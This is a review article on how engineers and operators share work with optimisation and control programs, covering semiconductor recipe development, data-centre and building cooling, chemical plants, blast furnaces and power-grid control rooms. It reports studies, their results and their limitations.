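Plotted against the amount of engineer's data, the median cost falls from A to C and then rises again. If the engineer spends *h* before the handover and the algorithm then needs *R*(*h*) to finish, the total is

*C*(*h*) = *h* + *R*(*h*)

At *h* = 0 the algorithm does all the development, which usually costs more than $105,000. At *h* = $105,000 the engineer has finished. Between these points, another batch from the engineer is worth running only if it lowers *R* by more than the batch costs. A batch of four costs $5,000 and each of the algorithm's trials costs $2,000, so the batch must save at least three of those trials.

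An engineer can easily save trials by choosing the early batches. With 11 settings and few data, the algorithm has little basis for choosing where to search, while an engineer knows roughly which pressures and gas flows produce a usable hole. Handing over too soon means paying for trials in regions the engineer would have ruled out.

Late batches save less because engineers are no longer good at choosing them. The engineers changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipe choices, while the algorithms routinely changed many at once. Near the target, a change that corrects the width of the hole may spoil the etch rate, and fixing that can require changing several other settings together. Kanarik said in a 2023 interview with Silicon Semiconductor, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, that even senior engineers seemed to be "shooting in the dark" during fine-tuning.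 After C, the engineer's recipes still gave the algorithm more data, but they cost more than they saved.

Kanarik and colleagues had to try all five handover points to find the best one. The best point depended on the engineer and the algorithm, and they expect it to depend on the process too. With looser targets, for example, the engineer might finish without a slow final stage, and the right side of the V might disappear. Kanarik said in the interview that the timing doesn't have to be exact, because a wide range of handover points still saved money.

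### The engineer's data and the narrowed range

The engineer gave the algorithm both data and a narrowed range, so the $52,000 result does not show how much each contributed. Kanarik and colleagues also estimated how often random choices would beat the engineer, which helps separate the two effects.

| Who chose the recipes | Range of settings | Engineer's data | Runs under $105,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
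| Random choice | Full | None | Under 0.2% |
| Gaussian process | Full | None | 11% |
| Random choice | Narrowed | None | 13% |
| Gaussian process | Narrowed | Up to A | 42% |
| Gaussian process | Narrowed | Up to a later point | 99% |

In the narrowed range, 0.27% of random recipes met the target. A budget of $105,000 pays for 52 recipes at $2,000 each, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)<sup>52</sup> = 13%. Random choice in the narrowed range therefore did about as well as the best algorithm in the full range.

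The data also mattered. The range was the same at every handover point, so the engineer's additional experiments produced the rise from 42% to 99%. The step from 13% to 42% is harder to interpret because it combines the algorithm's skill with the data up to A. Running the algorithm in the narrowed range with random starting data would separate the two, but the main results do not include such runs. Kanarik and colleagues also tried handovers without the narrowed range, and concluded that the algorithms needed the engineer's data to become competent and that adding the narrowed range was preferable.

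Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) reprint the ranges in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*. Senior engineers narrowed the pressure from 5–120 millitorr to 12–30 and the temperature from −15–80 °C to 20–45, and they fixed the pulse frequency. Across the ten settings that could still vary, the narrowed ranges cover about one part in 30,000 of the original space. The share of winning recipes among random samples rose only about 90-fold, a rough figure because it rests on a single success in the full range. If the random samples were spread evenly, the engineers had excluded most of the winning recipes. This did no harm in the game, where one winner was enough, but it could matter to a factory that wants the fastest or cheapest working recipe.

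### What the game can and cannot settle

The engineer made no choices after the handover, so the study supports dividing the work by phase but does not test human selection among the algorithm's proposals. Such selection could make a large difference, because the algorithms often began by exploring recipes that looked like a step backwards. An engineer with a veto might have saved money by rejecting these recipes, or might have deprived the algorithm of data it needed. Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will have to resist intervening.

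Within the game, the hybrid achieved complementarity, usually costing less than either the best engineer or the algorithms alone. But the 100 runs at each handover point all started from one engineer's single attempt and differed only in the algorithm's random choices. That engineer was the best of six, which made the benchmark hard for the algorithms to beat but also gave the hybrid unusually good data. Among the other players paired with the algorithms, senior engineers generally achieved lower costs, although one junior engineer did as well as the seniors.

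The wafers were simulated, and Gottscho describes such simulations as "not precisely predictive". A real etching machine also drifts, which could favour either the engineers or the algorithm. All the authors worked for Lam, which sells etching equipment and develops recipes to show customers what it can do. Kanarik said in 2023 that Lam was already using the approach on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures.

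The most important limitation is that the algorithms started the game without any equivalent of the engineers' years of training. Kanarik and colleagues therefore measured the early advantage of players with prior knowledge, and they suggested that giving algorithms such knowledge would allow earlier handovers.

### Algorithms that start with knowledge of the process

A simulator can supply this knowledge before anyone runs a wafer. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Lam, trained one neural network to imitate an etching process and another to produce a recipe for a desired hole. They then refined the second network on a simulated machine and met the same targets in five iterations, which they compare with at least 20 for Lam's hybrid and 84 for a senior engineer.

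The comparison is unfair to the engineer. Gu and colleagues took the figures of 20 and 84 from the Lam study instead of running all the methods on one simulator, and the five iterations exclude the data used for training. Large amounts of such data are available only if they are cheap. Gottscho reports that Lam trained a similar imitation of its simulator on 240,533 simulated recipes for about $30,000. The same number of real recipes, at $1,000 each, would have cost about $240 million.

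This approach also needs a simulator that matches the real machine. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simulator of the Bosch process, which cuts deep trenches in silicon by alternating etching with a protective coating. They adjusted eight parameters until the simulated trenches matched real ones. A language model, prompted with rules about how the parameters affect a trench, proposed values from the start. A statistical model began screening candidates once it had 36 simulations to learn from.

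| Source of candidates | Error after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1.858 |
| Random changes and language model | 0.772 |
| Random changes and statistical model | 0.974 |
| All three | 0.400 |

The language model helped most while data were scarce, as the engineer had in Lam's game, and the statistical model helped later. The comparison covers only one etching recipe and one random seed. Jia and colleagues were also calibrating a simulator rather than developing a recipe. But the comparison shows that early guidance can come from something other than an engineer.

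Language models have also developed recipes directly. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 tune atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. The models had to find how long to supply each gas, without earlier data on the process. They reported success in 199 of 200 simulated runs, usually after fewer than 20 experiments. They were less reliable at deciding when to stop. On one slow process, GPT-5 stopped at an average of 86% of the full growth per cycle when it started from short exposures. The task had only two settings, far fewer than Lam's, but stronger models have since replaced both o3 and GPT-5.

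Chip lithography, which prints circuit patterns on wafers, is a harder test. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model process manuals, tools for analysing the circuit layout, and a record of lessons from its own trials. In a comparison that involved no engineers, the model cut the average worst printing error on one type of chip layer from 18.3 nanometres to 5.4 in ten simulated trials, while Bayesian optimisation reached only 17.9. Bayesian optimisation could tune only a predefined set of settings, whereas the language model could write new correction rules. A language model with the same editing actions but without the rest of the system reached only 17.3, so general knowledge and freedom to edit do not alone explain the gain.

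*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) reports a test on real equipment. A language-model agent used the laboratory's calibration records to write recipes for coating mirrors with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. The thickness of each repeating pair of layers was off by 20% at first, 2.26% after one round of measured feedback, and 0.79% after a second. People still made some of the decisions, and the agent was controlling one thickness, not six measurements at once.

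### Putting the algorithm first

Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse order, with the algorithm first and the engineer last, which Kanarik and colleagues never did. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes their work on real production wafers. Their process uses a laser to cut a finished wafer into chips and, like Lam's etch, has 11 settings.

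| Who developed the process | Wafers per hour | Met the quality limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: standard settings from a database | 3.70 | No |
| Engineer, starting from the standard settings | 3.01 | Yes |
| Algorithm | 3.25 | Yes |
| Algorithm, then engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

The algorithm took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer typically needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The 3.25 came from its final model of the process and improved on the 2.81 from the best settings the algorithm had tried during the search.

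Leeftink and colleagues started this algorithm with an estimate, from an earlier run on plain silicon, of how sharply results change with the settings. Experts chose how its score weighed speed against strength and other qualities. Engineers' knowledge therefore shaped the early phase before the search began, but no engineer chose the early experiments.

The engineer's final contribution was also large, raising the speed by 24%. Most of the algorithm's search went into learning which settings chip the edges of the cuts. With a safe starting point, the engineer may have been able to trade spare quality for speed. The refined process made a wider cut, and its chips were 7–8% weaker on average, although the measurements varied too much to confirm a real loss. The hybrid also took more total effort than either the engineer or the algorithm alone, and each process had only one validation wafer.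 Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the laser machine.

*When Should AI Follow?* (2025) supports Lam's order instead. In its simulated searches, machine search created more value when it followed informed human judgement. The dicing result suggests that the order depends on which part of the task is hard. An engineer who knows where to look but struggles to meet several tight targets should go first, while one who would need weeks to find a working process but could then improve it may do better to go last.

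None of these later studies compared experienced engineers with an algorithm given good prior knowledge on the same etching task under Lam's cost rule. The human advantage in the early phase is therefore well supported only against algorithms without prior knowledge, and the dicing experiment shows that it is not universal. This advantage may last longest for new materials, which have no earlier data or calibrated simulator, but even there it is uncertain, because the battery experts in the tests by Xu and colleagues chose worse than random when the electrolytes were new to them.

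## Industrial plants that moved from recommended to automatic settings

Engineers develop an etch recipe once and then use it on thousands of wafers, but a running plant needs new settings every few minutes for years. Plant operators who must check every proposal therefore have far more work than Lam's engineers did. At some plants, operators first applied a program's recommendations themselves and later let the program apply them.

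### Google's data centres

A data centre uses pumps, chillers and cooling towers to carry away the heat from its servers. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how different settings would affect energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would keep the plant within its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

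*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a test at one live data centre, where the team switched the program's recommendations on and off. With them on, the site used up to 40% less energy for cooling. Data centres measure efficiency as the whole building's energy use divided by the computers' energy use. The part of this ratio above 1 is overhead, and it fell by 15%, which would lower a ratio of 1.20 to 1.17. Switching the program on and off at one site is a sound design, but Evans and Gao show only one typical day of testing and do not report how many times the team switched or how often the program issued recommendations.

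Two years later Google dropped the approval step. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a program that read thousands of sensors every five minutes. It chose whichever settings within its safety limits had the lowest predicted energy use and sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time.

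The operators suggested this change. They told the developers that the recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They asked whether the program could achieve similar savings without manual work. Gamble and Gao give no other reason for no longer requiring operators' approval, and they do not report that operators had chosen badly or that their delays had wasted energy.

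The energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline when automatic control began and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of data. Winter weather may also have contributed, since one operator praised the program for using it to produce colder water.

The fall from 40% to 30% does not measure the effect of removing the operators. The 40% figure compares one site with recommendations on and off, while the 30% figure is an average over several sites, each compared with its own past performance. The developers had also restricted the automatic program to a narrower range of settings for safety. Neither account reports a test in which the same program ran both with and without operator approval.

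### Cooling two commercial sites

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe testing a similar program at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building control systems. Every five minutes, their program chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use.

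In each cycle it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities with limits, such as the temperature of the chilled water. The program used the average prediction *μ* and the spread *σ* among the networks in two steps:

1. It kept a candidate only if *μ* + *σ* stayed within every limit.
2. Among the remaining candidates, it ran the one with the lowest *μ* + *σ* for energy.

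Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F. A candidate with a predicted peak of 44.5 °F and a spread of 0.8 °F fails, because the sum is 45.3 °F. If one surviving candidate is predicted to use 500 kilowatts with a spread of 10, and another 490 with a spread of 30, the program runs the first, because its sum is 510 and the other's is 520. In 5% of cycles, the program instead tried a promising candidate that the networks disagreed about.

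A building operator had to flip a switch before the program could take control, and Trane or the researchers could turn it off whenever its actions made them uneasy. People therefore decided when the program had control, but not which actions it took.

The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller, which ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The program used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex, and broke the comfort limits about as often as the old controller. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the program might save more compared with an ordinary plant. But it saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, and the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so the midsummer saving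 might be smaller.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with past years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts it as a case of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that it consists of two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to theirs. Separate Google work on direct control, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), used a learning program to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor.

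The alternating days could also have tested the effect of human approval if a third set had been added, on which an operator accepted or refused the same program's proposals. Luo and colleagues did not include such days, so their savings show that the program did better than fixed rules but not whether it did better without a person.

### Coal boilers whose operators kept the decision

In a coal-fired power station, operators adjust dozens of valves and dampers so that the coal burns completely. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program on one to two years of records from such plants and installed it at four Chinese power stations. The program displays a recommended value under the current value of each setting, and the operator makes every change by hand. It marks large gaps between the current and recommended values in red and medium gaps in yellow, so an operator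 watching more than 70 settings can see which to change first.

The researchers tested the system by having operators follow its recommendations for an hour or more. The table gives the largest rise in combustion efficiency during each test, in percentage points.

| Power station | Load | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 |
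| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 |

Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests ran for only an hour or two, so they cannot show whether a gain would last that long. Taking the highest point of a fluctuating measurement also exaggerates the effect. However, exhaust temperature and other signs of better combustion improved too, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance.

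No comparison boiler ran without recommendations, so some or all of the gain could have come from operators paying closer attention during a test. The program never controlled a boiler directly, and Zhan and colleagues do not report how many of its recommendations operators followed in daily use. They did the work at JD Technology, which developed the system for power-plant clients.

### A distillation column under direct control

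At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Changes in the weather kept upsetting this balance, and conventional automatic controllers had not managed to maintain it.

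Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning program on a simulator of an ENEOS chemical plant. Operators then reviewed the program's settings for six months and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. A manager at the plant said in the article that the long review reduced the risk and helped operators trust the program.

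After the review, the program took over the valves. Yokogawa (2022) reported that it ran them for 35 days in a row, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while people only monitored it, and that all the product met the required standards. The plant changed owners in April 2022, when JSR's synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) reported nearly a year of operation, including summer and winter, with 40% less steam than under manual control. By 2026 the program had run the column for more than four years.

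The 40% saving applies to the steam formerly used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than all the steam the column used. Yokogawa, which sells this kind of control as a service, does not give the amounts of steam or the dates of the manual baseline. None of the accounts includes the steam use during the six months when operators typed in the settings. If most of the saving had already appeared by then, the switch to automatic settings saved labour but little additional steam.

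It is also unclear whether the program coped with changes to the plant without being modified. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the program continued unchanged after a maintenance shutdown that altered the plant. But *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa customer case study, describes a new and more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the shutdown.

In the same case study, a plant staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the program, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The product stayed within its standards, so the unfamiliar moves did no apparent harm. If operators had had to approve each move, they might have refused some of them. The six-month review could have shown how often operators refused moves, but the accounts give no number.

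### A blast furnace with both modes

The Japanese steelmaker JFE Steel built a control system that can run either with operators' approval or automatically. A blast furnace melts iron from ore, and its operators try to keep the metal at around 1,500 °C. If the metal gets too cool, it can solidify and shut the furnace down, and overheating it wastes fuel. *Automation on thermal control of blast furnace* (Masuda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes the program, which predicts the metal's temperature up to ten hours ahead and proposes how much powdered coal to blow in. It calculates every 15 minutes and leaves at least half an hour between actions.

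The system's semi-automatic mode needs the operator's approval, while its automatic mode allows only a veto. These modes are the fifth and sixth levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In Masuda and colleagues' example, the operator has five seconds to read the proposed changes and the reason for them, which is hardly enough time to judge whether to veto them.

The trial on the real furnace used only the semi-automatic mode, in case a malfunction caused a sudden drop in temperature. Operators accepted every proposal unchanged, and the typical error in temperature was 1.6 °C smaller than under manual operation. Automatic mode would have carried out the same actions slightly sooner, so the improvement came from the program's choices, and approval served only as a safeguard. But the operators may have accepted the proposals because the trial's rules called for it, so their acceptance is weak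 evidence of how they would behave in daily work.

The trial also left out some of the hardest conditions. Operators could stop using the program when the temperature was more than 35 °C above or 30 °C below target, or when poor gas flow had kept the air blast low for over two hours. If the manual periods used for comparison included such conditions, the results are biased in the program's favour.

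JFE's new blast furnace display leaves decisions to operators, so the company has not moved steadily towards removing them. Operators can use it to try out hypothetical actions and see the predicted results. Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues (2026) describe the display in *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation*, and write that nobody has yet fully automated a blast furnace because some of what happens inside is too hard to model. If the metal solidifies, recovery takes more than a month.

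### What operators know that the program does not

Operators at JFE can see the colour and particle size of the raw material, which the plant's data do not record. Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara (2022), in *An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace*, found that this helps them act before a change shows up in the measurements. The neural network they trained on five recorded measurements was poor at predicting whether operators would raise, lower or hold the coal rate. They report 71% accuracy, but always predicting "hold" would have been right for 77% of the test data. When operators made a sound change, the network predicted it only 37% of the time.

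The operators were sometimes wrong too. In one case they cut the coal although the furnace was already cooling, and the metal ended up more than 50 °C below target. The older guidance program gave wrong advice at times, especially when the raw material changed. The operators' mistakes and the program's had partly different causes, which is a reason to expect some benefit from combining the judgment of both.

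Operators can also draw on their knowledge of production plans. At JFE, they change the air blast, which largely sets how fast the furnace makes iron. Masuda and colleagues' program cannot predict these changes, so when it adjusts the coal flow after a large one, it uses a forecast of production only two hours ahead. An operator who knows that the steelworks will need less iron tonight could refuse an action based on steady production.

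Maintenance can suddenly change how a plant performs or what its sensors read. Luo and colleagues describe how dirt and scale slowly reduce a chiller's efficiency until someone cleans it and the efficiency jumps back up. Recalibrating a thermometer causes a similar jump in its readings. Someone who knows about the maintenance can discount the old data at once, whereas the program has to learn from new measurements. Luo and colleagues also found sensors that were stuck, gave impossible values or used different units from the limits, and they needed help from Trane and the building's managers to resolve some of these problems.

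Requiring an operator's approval does not always protect against a bad sensor. At one of the cooling sites, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main pipe. The program learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F in the main pipe, the limit there. An operator comparing 47 with the limit of 45 could easily have refused a correct action.

People can give a program much of this knowledge without approving its actions. The boiler operators can type in the coal's chemical composition, which the sensors do not measure. Before the cooling trials, the building managers helped draw up 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on their effects. This took a lot of work because the managers, who could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, had never needed to list every one in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the program with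 no permitted action, and others forbade things that the old controller did routinely.

As on C-2U, this is a better reason for keeping a person on watch than for having them approve each action. The managers were good at judging a situation they could see, but an operator who approves an action has to judge one that does not exist yet, and may have less information about it than the program used in its forecast. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing advice from language models in industrial plants, accordingly separates the diagnosis of a problem from the action proposed to fix it. A proposal can rest on a correct diagnosis and still break an operating procedure, rely on a poor sensor or come too late.

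### What approval costs

The operator's workload depends on how often the program proposes new settings. A cooling program that acts every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. If an operator needed one minute to check each set of 12 settings, approval would take 4.8 hours a day. An operator who checked once an hour would use one proposal in twelve, and the plant would run on old settings while the weather and the cooling load changed. On JFE's furnace, a one-minute check makes almost no difference, because a change in the coal rate takes about eight hours to have its full effect.

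Operators can also leave recommendations unused. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) reports on a deployment in which operators accept a program's recommended transfers or replace them with their own. It measures adoption by amount:

adoption = accepted transfers / (accepted transfers + manual transfers)

The average rose from 23.92% before a new program was introduced to 73.93% afterwards. The deployment may not resemble an industrial plant, but it shows how much advice can go unused. Before the new program, an estimate of savings that assumed operators followed every recommendation would have been far too high.

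The adoption rate may rise because the advice has improved, because managers have told operators to use it, or because operators have stopped checking it, so a high rate does not by itself show better control. The rate also leaves out recommendations that operators rejected without making a transfer of their own, so it does not measure the share of recommendations they accepted. To find out whether rejections help, a plant would have to record each rejected recommendation and what the operator did instead, then let the program act alone in a random sample of similar cases where a mistake would do little harm.

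## Recommended actions in power-grid control rooms

Grid operators still decide which of a program's recommendations to use. At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, the GridOptions program was designed to offer operators 20 to 30 switching plans for the next day, whereas JFE's furnace program proposes one action for approval.

### Relieving an overloaded line

A line or transformer can carry only so much power before it overheats, and congestion occurs when the flow reaches or passes that limit. Operators also try to keep the grid N-1 secure, meaning it can survive the loss of any one component. If two parallel lines each run at 60% of their limit and one fails, the other must carry 120%. By the N-1 standard, the pair is already congested, although neither line is overloaded.

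The cheapest remedy is usually to change the grid's topology, which is how its parts are connected. Lines meet in a substation at metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two nodes, which sends power along different routes. Operators can also pay power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch, or isolate part of the grid and temporarily give up N-1 security.

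Each remedy has a last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*). If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes, operators have 15 minutes to choose a switching action that takes five minutes. A change in generation that takes an hour would already be too late.

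Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched a senior TenneT operator go through these remedies. The load on one connection had risen to 110%, although the forecast showed no congestion there. When it reached 120%, the operator tested two new switching arrangements in a simulator, but neither helped enough. Redispatch would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid, which ended the overload but left no backup. He then arranged for two producers to cut their output as a lasting remedy. While he waited, he found that the overload was caused by a plant that had declared an output of 0 megawatts but was producing 70.

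His programs displayed measurements and ran the calculations he requested, but none suggested a remedy. GridOptions plans from forecasts, so it could not have prepared for an overload the forecast missed.

### Why nobody can check every switching plan

In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) counted 252,094 topologies for part of the Dutch grid on one very congested day, with at most three couplers open at a time. An operator who checked one every minute, day and night, would need 175 days to check them all.

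A day's plan specifies a topology for each hour. Ten of the hours had 39,180 available topologies and the others had about half as many, which makes roughly 10<sup>106</sup> possible plans. Groeneveld and colleagues reduced the search by grouping consecutive hours with the same topology into blocks. A plan that switches five times has six blocks, and 24 hours can be divided into six blocks in only 33,649 ways. Their search took less than three minutes, not counting the time needed to calculate the power flows for each topology.

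They scored a plan *s* first on its worst loading:

*L*(*s*) = max<sub>*t*</sub> max<sub>*b*</sub> *u<sub>b</sub>*(*g<sub>t</sub>*, *t*)

Here *g<sub>t</sub>* is the topology in hour *t*, and *u<sub>b</sub>* is the load on component *b* after the worst single failure, as a share of that component's limit. A plan with *L* below 100% has no N-1 overload all day. The other three scores were the largest number of open couplers, the number of topology changes, and the hours spent away from the normal topology, in which all couplers are closed.

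The search found 163,807,652 Pareto-optimal plans, but these had only 83 different combinations of scores. On average, about two million plans shared each combination and could not be ranked by score. An operator might still prefer one of them, for example because a maintenance crew is working in one of the substations.

In the same data, the operator's choice depends heavily on the program that draws up the list. The normal topology would have exceeded the N-1 limit in nearly every hour, with a peak of 144%. The exact search found plans that stayed below 100%, including one at about 80%. An evolutionary search, a common substitute when an exact one is too slow, found only 9 of the 83 combinations and no plan below 100%, so an operator choosing from its list could not have avoided the overload. These results come from one day and a simplified model of power flow, and the gap may be smaller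 on other days.

### How GridOptions draws up its list

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version of the program, which works in six steps, in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. Operators check the next day's grid every evening and can wait about an hour for the program's results.

1. It estimates the load on the grid for every permitted topology in every hour, both with everything working and after each single failure. For speed, it uses a linear approximation of the power-flow equations.
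2. It drops topologies that would cause an overload and favours those that remain usable for many hours in a row, while keeping enough choices for each hour.
3. It treats each remaining topology in each hour as a point on a map and finds the cheapest routes through the day. It repeats this with many random sets of weights on its objectives.
4. It groups the resulting plans by the substations they involve. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few that rarely switch. This leaves 20 to 30 plans.
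5. The simulator that operators already use checks these plans with the full equations.
6. A dashboard displays the results.

Each route's score is a weighted sum of five objectives, and lower is better: the load with everything working, the load after the worst failure, the number of switching times, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching needed to get from one topology to the next. In a simplified example with two objectives, route A peaks at 98% load and switches once, while route B peaks at 85% and switches four times. If each percentage point adds 0.2 to the score and each switch adds 1, A scores 20.6 and B scores 21, so A ranks higher. If each point adds 0.5 instead, A scores 50 and B scores 46.5, so B ranks higher. Because the weights are random, both kinds of route appear on the list, and the operator decides how much extra switching to accept for a lower load.

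The GridOptions dashboard shows each plan hour by hour, with its highest load, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning thresholds. Operators usually look first at the plan that keeps all couplers closed, which they prefer whenever it is safe. If that plan has red hours, they add other plans to the table to compare them, and open a list of the overloads that each failure would cause. Drawings of the substations show which switches to change. The operator then selects a plan and arranges the switching with colleagues, since GridOptions never operates switches itself.

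TenneT's first deployment was simpler than this design. The full calculation took too long, and a new list every evening risked overwhelming operators, who needed to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they could use it. TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist instead. Only the last two steps ran for each new day. The developers ran the earlier steps offline on past days and revised the list about once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators.

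A fixed list makes comparison easier but can leave out the best plan for a particular day. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, also want to give operators a small set of topologies that work across many patterns of demand and renewable generation. But *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) found that on real European grids, optimising for different hours gave very different results. A short list may therefore work better for nine familiar substations than for a national grid.

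According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. That would bring a line at 115% down to between 92% and 104%, ending some overloads but not others. They also found the plans significantly better than the ones operators often consider, but they do not give the figures or the number of days. The comparison covers the plans on the list, so it does not measure how well operators choose among them.

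### What the operators thought of it

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. In the first round, each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. In the second, three of them carried out a few larger tasks and rated the workload and usability.

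| Measure | Score, 0 to 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the set tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

The researchers chose two of those three operators because they had done very well in the first round, so the workload and usability scores probably make the tool look better than it is. Even these operators gave it a lower rating, 3 or 4 out of 5, for how well its functions were integrated. In the first round, four of the eight operators had needed some help, two of them only with the substation drawings. The group had little experience with AI tools and was neutral about relying on them.

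The three operators also followed almost exactly the sequence of steps the designers expected. This shows that the dashboard is easy to follow, but the study does not report which plans the operators selected or whether those plans were good. The researchers argue that showing operators evidence for and against several options protects them from automation bias and undue distrust. They did not test this, because none of the sessions included a poor proposal. They also did not compare the operators with colleagues working without GridOptions or with a program choosing alone.

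Koster heard more complaints during two half-shifts in the control room, mostly about the forecasts behind such tools. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and included no reasons for the congestion they predicted. Operators had to search several systems to find those reasons, and they could not use the program to test their own ideas.

### Letting operators change the list

Hypervision is a design for giving operators that ability. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) proposed it at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. The design would replace dozens of separate screens with one interface that ranks tasks by importance and lets operators direct the program as well as receive its advice.

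Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) applied the idea to GridOptions in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. In their design, an operator who dislikes the listed plans can change the problem and run the search again. For example, the operator can fix the arrangement of one substation and let the program optimise the others, or restrict the search to one region. This is hybrid control, because part of each plan comes from the operator. It also gives operators a way to turn down every option, which the chemical engineering postgraduates had asked for.

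The kind of search depends on how much time is left.

| Time frame | What the operator asks for |
|---|---|
| Real time, after an unplanned failure | One plan for the affected region, within five minutes |
| Later the same day | A series of measures that build on one another, in case the congestion worsens |
| The day before | Plans for different weather forecasts, each tested against the other forecasts |

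The operator can also pin a plan to the screen and watch whether it still works as new forecasts come in. With several plans pinned, the operator can delay the final choice until shortly before the deadline, when the forecast is more reliable.

Hypervision for GridOptions is still a prototype. Two experts reviewed Koster's mock-up, but no operators tested it. One of them, the lead engineer for the optimisation tool, questioned how much control the operator should have, reasoning that a properly constrained optimiser should ideally do the job perfectly by itself.

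How far he is right depends on how much of the operators' knowledge can be turned into constraints. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected some of this knowledge by showing operators proposed topologies and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints, which should spare operators from rejecting the same kind of plan every evening. Such constraints can't capture facts that are true for only one day, such as a power plant producing 70 megawatts after declaring none.

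### One engineer and a single recommendation

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested a different kind of aid, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT). It uses a neural network trained on simulated failures to recommend one sequence of actions, displayed as text on a large monitor. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a study with one participant, a power-system research engineer who had worked for several utilities.

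The participant ran a simulated grid with 118 nodes in a replica control room. After some training, he worked through seven scenarios, each once with ACAT's advice and once without, on different days. In each one he had to find the problem that a possible failure would cause, choose a remedy and carry it out, which took about ten minutes. He also had a paper operations manual.

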